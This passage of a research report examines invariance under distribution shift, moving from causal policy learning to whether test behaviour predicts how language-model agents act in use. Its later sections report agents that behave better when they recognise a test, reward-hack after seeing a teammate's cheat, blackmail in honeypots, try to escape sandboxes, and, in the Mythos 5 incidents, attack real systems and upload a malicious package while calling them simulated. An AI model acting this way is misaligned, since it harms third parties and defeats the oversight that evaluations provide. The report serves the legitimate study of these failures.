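This is because each action then has the same expected reward for a given patient in every environment, so the best action is also the same. If the doctor's records included U, the best policy would give drug 1 when K + U is positive and earn 1.13 for any g. In principle, data from a single environment would be enough to learn this policy if they covered all feature values and the model were flexible enough.

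Choosing a policy differs from the prediction problems earlier in the report in the order of events. A diagnostic model may use surgical ink or a chest tube, which are consequences of the diagnosis it has to predict. A policy receives its features before it acts and before any reward exists, so none of them can be an effect of the reward. In this setting, a feature can be misleading only through a hidden variable whose distribution, or whose link to the features, changes across environments. Before looking for invariant policies, a developer should therefore check whether the records omit any relevant variable.

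### Why the records need resampling

Invariance is harder to test for decisions than for predictions, because an earlier policy chose the actions in the records. Suppose the doctors gave drug 1 to 90% of patients with a positive value of the marker M and 10% of those with a negative value. Among patients with K = 0, the average recorded reward is 0.45 where g = 1 and −0.45 where g = −1. Comparing these averages directly would lead us to reject K as unstable, although the difference comes entirely from the doctors' use of M. If they had assigned the drugs by coin toss, the average would have been 0 in both environments.

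Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore draw a new sample from the records to imitate a policy that uses only the features being tested. They select records using the weight

(probability of the recorded action under the imitated policy) / (its probability under the old policy).

To imitate a coin toss, a choice that went against the marker gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a choice that followed it gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. This works only if the old policy gave every action a nonzero probability. The next step is an ordinary invariance test on the new sample. Under the method's assumptions, imitating a single policy for each feature set is enough.

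The method needs a lot of data. The proof that the test is valid requires the size of the new sample to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of records, so 10,000 hospital records might leave around 100 usable cases.

The full procedure tests every subset of the features, learns the best policy for each subset that passes, and keeps the policy with the highest estimated reward. It can return a useful policy even if the passing subsets have no feature in common, because it doesn't take their intersection as ICP does. Both methods assume that what is stable in training stays stable elsewhere.

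### Simulations and warfarin doses

In simulations with three actions and the same causal structure as the drug example, Saengkyongam and colleagues trained policies on 10,000 cases from two or six environments. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best policy for each new environment. The invariant policy's regret stayed below a limit however different the new environments were, but that of the policy using the unstable feature did not. In the table above, the K-only policy falls at most 0.33 short of the best policy, while the other can fall almost 2 short.

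Another experiment repeated the test 500 times, with between 1,000 and 81,000 cases, to check whether it finds the right features. The test kept the invariant set about 95% of the time or more, and rejected the other sets more often as the sample grew. With the same total number of cases, it detected unstable sets better when the data came from six environments instead of two.

Saengkyongam and colleagues studied real patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies from person to person. The data covered 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents, and included each patient's best dose. A policy chose a low, medium or high dose from up to ten features, two of them genetic, and lost reward in proportion to how far the chosen dose was from the best one. To approximate continents, the researchers sorted the research groups into four clusters by the racial mix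 of their patients. They tested on each cluster in turn after training on the other three.

The invariant policies did about as well as policies chosen for their training reward and policies that used all ten features. Thams (2022), in *Causality and Distribution Shift*, plots average rewards of roughly −13 to −7 for all three methods, where 0 would mean matching the best dose. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that the clusters may not have differed much. We would also expect this result if the ten features captured most of what mattered.

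To create the problem that the method is meant to solve, they then removed the two genetic features and added an artificial one, calculated from them with a weight that changed between clusters. Rewards ranged from about −18 to −8. The invariant policies earned more than both alternatives in most of the test clusters, and nearly as much as policies chosen by someone who knew which feature to avoid. The exception was the third cluster, where the test failed to reject the artificial feature, possibly because its relationship to the dose varied too little among the other three clusters.

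Saengkyongam and colleagues also divided the feature sets into four groups with similar training rewards. Within a group, the sets with higher p-values in the invariance test tended to give better policies in the new cluster, so stability helped to identify the better policy when training performance was about equal. However, the researchers had built the instability into these data. On the unaltered data, choosing by stability neither helped nor hurt.

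### Only the difference between actions has to be stable

The reward may differ between environments for reasons unrelated to the decision. For example, one hospital's patients may be healthier than another's whatever treatment they get. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires only that the difference in expected reward between actions, given the chosen features, be the same in every environment.

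In their example, e is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other, and U is hidden:

X = eU + noise,
reward = 2e + X + U + noise, plus 1 + X if the patient receives the treatment.

No set of features passes the stricter test, because the term 2e shifts every reward. On simulated data, a test of the hypothesis that the reward given X is stable gave a p-value of 0.01. But the benefit of treatment is 1 + X in both environments, and the same hypothesis for this benefit gave a p-value of 0.64. A policy can therefore treat patients with X above −1 in either environment.

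The weaker condition gives similar guarantees. The best policy based on it does at least as well as always choosing the same action, and it is worst-case optimal if the unstable features are useless for choosing between actions in at least one environment.

*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* tests this approach on data from HeartSteps, a 42-day trial in which a phone app randomly sent 37 adults suggestions to take a walk. The paper treats each of the 27 people who used the app as an environment, so the target environment is a new user. A policy based on features with a stable effect worked better for new users than one that used all available information, although the study was only partly based on real data.

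### Decisions in sequence

A robot's action also changes the situations it will face next, an effect that contextual bandits don't model. Two papers from 2020 applied invariance to tasks where actions have this effect.

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) adapted the idea behind IRM to reinforcement learning in *Invariant Policy Optimization*. Their method looks for a representation on which a single policy is optimal in every training environment. They report significantly better results in new environments than standard reinforcement learning on three problems: controlling a simple linear system, moving through a grid world, and having a robot open doors with different physical properties.

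In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) studied block Markov decision processes, where an underlying state determines what happens but each environment may present the same state differently, as when a camera films the same robot against another background. If the state's variables are already separate, they apply ICP repeatedly to find the causes of the reward, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

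The repetition matters because a policy has to plan. Suppose a robot's reward depends on its distance from a goal. Its next distance depends on its speed, and its next speed on the slope of the floor. Distance is the only direct cause of the reward, but a robot that ignored speed and slope could not control its distance. The background influences none of these variables, so the procedure leaves it out. For images, where the variables are not separate, Zhang and colleagues used a gradient-based method similar to IRM.

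Saengkyongam and colleagues point out that neither paper proves its policies will work in new environments. They also show that Sonar and colleagues' condition is weaker than their own, because the same action can be best in every environment even if its advantage varies, and their guarantees require more than knowing which action is best. Methods modelled on IRM probably also share its practical weaknesses, such as needing many environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues' later theory has firmer guarantees but covers only single decisions. They leave longer sequences to future work and say that the role of invariance there is not yet fully understood.

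### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) reverse the argument so far and reason from stability to causes. They prove that an agent with low regret under a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that influence its reward, however it was trained.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent decides whether to treat patients it knows nothing about individually. Treating an ill patient earns 1, treating a healthy one loses 1, and not treating earns 0. We tell the agent that one intervention has exposed a share q of the patients to a toxin and another has made all the others healthy. If exposure causes illness with probability p, treatment earns 2qp − 1 on average, so an optimal agent starts treating when q passes 1/(2p). If we raise q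 and the agent switches at 0.625, p must be 0.8. Repeating this with an intervention that prevents exposure reveals whether exposure has a causal effect on illness, not just a correlation with it.

We can infer p less precisely from an imperfect agent. If its regret is at most 0.05, it could switch anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, and we would infer a p between 0.76 and 0.84. In general, when regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows roughly in proportion to it.

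The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects the reward directly, not by changing other variables that influence the reward.
- No single decision is best under every possible distribution of the variables, since otherwise the agent would not need to know anything about them.
- The shifts include interventions on each relevant variable and mixtures of these interventions.
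- The agent knows which shift has occurred and can adapt its policy.

Even then, the result allows for exceptional cases in which the numbers happen to cancel.

The last assumption separates this theorem from the results on invariant policies. The K-only policy in the drug example is perfectly stable, but it falls 0.18 short of the best policy at g = 1 and 0.32 short at g = −5. It has a good worst case without low regret everywhere, so the theorem doesn't imply that it contains a causal model. To meet the condition, an agent would have to use the marker one way where g is positive and the opposite way where g is negative. A developer therefore can't conclude from steady scores that a policy has learned the causes. The theorem also requires far more shifts than any practical test would include.

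*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the argument to sequential tasks, where actions do change later states. It replaces the range of shifts with a range of goals, and shows that an agent able to reach sufficiently complex goals must have learned to predict the results of its actions, though an agent that is optimal only for immediate results need not have. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work with theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty.

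### CoinRun and the feature that never varied

Even an accurate model of the world does not determine what an agent will pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can train on thousands of different layouts. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

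The agents learned to play new levels well, but when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They could still avoid the obstacles, so their skill had carried over but the goal had not.

A stability test on levels like those in training would have missed this. The obstacles and scenery varied from level to level, but the position of the coin relative to the end did not, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward in every level. ICP has the same limitation with two identical hospitals, because even thousands of environments are no more informative than one if the feature that matters is the same in all of them.

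Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Even a small share of such levels made the agents much less likely to ignore the coin. The random placement helped because it separated the two goals, which no number of extra ordinary levels could have done.

A developer can use the same levels to select between finished policies, but only by scoring those levels separately from the rest. Suppose the coin is in a random place in 2% of the test levels, and an agent that always runs to the end touches it in half of those. Across all levels, this agent collects 99% of the coins, and one that seeks the coin collects 100%. A difference that small could easily be due to the random seed. On the altered levels alone, the scores are 50% and 100%.

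## Does stable behaviour in tests predict how a language-model agent behaves in use?

A language-model agent answers questions and also takes actions, such as running code or sending emails. Developers test agents in many simulated situations before release, and could choose the candidate whose behaviour changes least across those situations. They would also have to assume that behaviour that is stable in the tests will stay the same in real use.

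All these situations are tests. Like the position of the coin in CoinRun, this feature never varies during testing, so more tests of the same kind can't reveal whether an agent's behaviour depends on it.

### When "test or use" becomes a feature

Suppose an agent classifies a share d of tests as tests, and wrongly classifies a share f of real tasks as tests. It misbehaves at rate a when it classifies the situation as a test and at rate b when it doesn't. If tests and real tasks are otherwise alike, then

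misbehaviour in use − misbehaviour in tests = (d − f)(b − a).

The gap is zero if the agent can't tell tests from real tasks (d = f), or if it behaves the same whether it classifies a task as a test or as real (a = b). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) calls the second property evaluation invariance. If a is larger than b, the agent behaves worse in tests than in use.

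### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built *EvalDetectBench* to measure how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then asked 12 models questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to arise from a genuine need. A model's AUROC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

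These figures measure what models can do when asked directly, not whether they consider the question unprompted. The records of real use also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

Other evidence suggests that models often distinguish tests from real use without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of any of the six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. Models' written reasoning also includes remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate than in its earlier models.

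### Whether recognition changes behaviour

There is less evidence on a and b, and it is less consistent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies from the same year. Knecht and others found that reasoning models' remarks that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. Nayan and others found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

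Anthropic's audits of its own models suggest that recognising a test plays a larger role. A judge scored how far a model's internal state represented the situation as a test and how far this influenced a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema notes that Anthropic says little about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

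peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly by adding one line to the start of a task that tempts models to cheat. The line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 27 points |

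Choosing the model whose behaviour changed least would select Fable 5.1, which cheated more in both conditions. However, tests are a worse guide to how Fable 5.2 behaves in use. If both models recognise 80% of tests and mistake 20% of real tasks for tests, and the rates without the line are those for tasks they consider real, Fable 5.2 would cheat in about 12% of tests and 29% of real tasks, and Fable 5.1 in 54% and 56%. Fable 5.2 is still the better choice, but its cheating rate in tests would be less than half its rate in real tasks. The experiment covers one task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

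*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic suppressed a model's internal signals associated with test awareness and found more misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. This also suggests that recognising a test can make a model look better aligned than it is.

### Training the same response with and without a cue

If a cue shouldn't matter, a developer can train the model to ignore it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked on two kinds of cue in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In sycophancy, the model agrees with a wrong answer that the user mentions. In a jailbreak, extra text, such as a role-playing story, gets the model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

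Both methods start from a pair of prompts, one plain and one with the cue added. In the output version, the model answers the plain prompt and is then trained to give the same answer to the prompt with the cue. Because the model supplies its own target answers, nobody has to write them, and they don't go out of date when the developer's guidelines change.

The activation version works on the model's internal state before it starts to answer. It minimizes the average, over layers and word positions, of

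‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²,

where h is the activation in the model during training and h₀ the activation in the original model. The average covers only the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share.

Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally, and the output version did so without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. Jailbreaks separated them more clearly. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful:

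| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation version | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output version | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one of the jailbreak sets, the output version cut the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more requests it should have answered. Irpan and colleagues chose each method's learning rate by a score that combined safety with helpfulness. Some other settings gave smaller safety gains with fewer unnecessary refusals, so choosing a setting involves the same trade-off as choosing a penalty weight. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

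Consistency is useful only if the original behaviour is good. If a model answers a harmful request stated plainly, training it to be consistent would teach it to answer that request in every form. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but complied with the jailbreak. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much of the prompt.

In principle, the same training could make a model ignore signs that it is being tested. A line like peralice's is easy to add or remove, but writing pairs that cover every subtle sign, such as unnaturally tidy phrasing, would be much harder. Training on only the obvious signs might leave the model sensitive to the rest. However, reward models trained on paraphrases also improved on other kinds of alteration, so some carry-over to subtler signs is plausible.

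### Tests that resemble the training data

Even if a model can't recognise tests, its scores may be misleading because it has trained on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic using staged temptations called honeypots. In these, an agent with a strong goal gets the chance to pursue it by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each gave in:

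| Additional training data | Size (tokens, or pieces of words) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two versions tie on the honeypots, and fit-based selection could not separate them. But in a broader automated audit, the version trained on advice did best on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour. In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, so they look quite unlike the honeypots.

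Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on cases like the test reduced misalignment on that test but not on the separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Other training data that looked nothing like the honeypots also helped. In one experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding varied instructions and unneeded software tools to ordinary safety training gave a small but significant improvement. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

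When used for model selection, a score on situations that resemble the training data measures fit, much as accuracy on held-out patients from hospitals A and B does. This remains true even if the developer writes a hundred variants of the dilemma and the agent behaves well in all of them. A stability score is informative about new situations only if the developer keeps whole kinds of situation out of training. If the developer later trains on the test situations, the score no longer serves as a warning.

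### When a teammate cheats

Tests usually involve one agent, but deployed agents increasingly work in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one check was faulty. Only code written to exploit the fault could pass that check, and the instructions forbade such code. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the check, or report the fault.

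Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When they could see a shared record in which the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% did. Neither the models nor the rule against cheating had changed. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
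| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |

A developer who looked only at the column without cheats would choose gpt-4.1, but gpt-5.6-terra cheats much less once a cheat is in view. Each figure comes from 78 agents, so the 8-point difference between the two models in the column without cheats could be due to chance, but the 28-point difference after one accepted cheat is far too large to be.

The agents' behaviour depended partly on what seemed permitted. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without any example to copy. But the record also showed agents a working method, which they could still use after the cheat was rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

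Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Developers would want this kind of stability, but Vaid cautions that how the models rank may depend on the setting. In other research, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### When the surroundings are real

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases of the opposite mismatch, in which the models were in a test but their actions had real effects. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given it access.

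In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its environment as simulated despite clear evidence that it was real.

To check whether this description explained the model's actions, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record and edited the evidence. Stronger signs of a real internet made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. A model's stated view of whether it is in a test may therefore be an excuse for an action rather than its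 cause, which the simple formula above doesn't allow for.

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, supports this reading. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would cause real harm. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

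The tests before release had given no warning of this. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. After the incidents, it built simulated scenarios with the same features, and the two models no longer looked alike:

| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Attempt to escape a restricted computer |
|---|---|---|
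| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the table, choosing the lowest average of the two rates favours Mythos 5.1, while choosing the lowest worst-case rate favours Sonnet 5. Anthropic doubts that the scenarios can rank its models precisely, partly because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the hacking exercise, every model that did serious harm had described the situation as fake in some way, correctly in this case. Real use might therefore produce less harm than these figures suggest, unless the model mistakes real surroundings for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did.

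### Which behaviour should stay the same?

An agent's actions can change when the relevant facts change, but the rule connecting the facts to the action has to stay fixed. For example, the agent should attack a practice network if the owner has asked it to, and not otherwise. This rule is an invariant relationship in the sense used earlier.

In the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. A score that penalised every change in behaviour would mark the model down for holding back.

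A useful test therefore needs two kinds of paired cases. In the first, only an irrelevant detail changes, such as a line about a benchmark, and the agent should act as before. In the second, a relevant fact changes, such as who owns the target, and the agent should act differently, which an agent that refuses everything would fail to do.

Someone still has to decide what is relevant, and simulation is a hard case. An attack on a simulated company harms nobody, so one could argue that an agent may behave differently there. Anthropic's constitution, as cheema quotes it, instead advises Claude "to behave as if the consequences may be real". The PyPI incident strongly supports that advice, because an agent that relaxes its standards in simulations does harm when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

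Paired tests also can't fully identify the rule, since different rules can agree on every case tested. In a small experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, models were trained first on different statements of values and then on identical examples of cheese preferences. They later expressed different values about subjects such as art and transport.

### How one developer chose

Anthropic has described how it chose between two trained versions of Mythos 5, without mentioning stability as a criterion. The first version had trained on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second had trained without those tasks and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. It scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version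 much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a midway copy of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

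The original comparison treated a difference too small to distinguish from noise as no difference. More test runs, or a maximum acceptable loss set in advance, would have been a better basis for the decision. But a stability score might not have helped. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so a score calculated on its existing tests would not have covered the situation that mattered.
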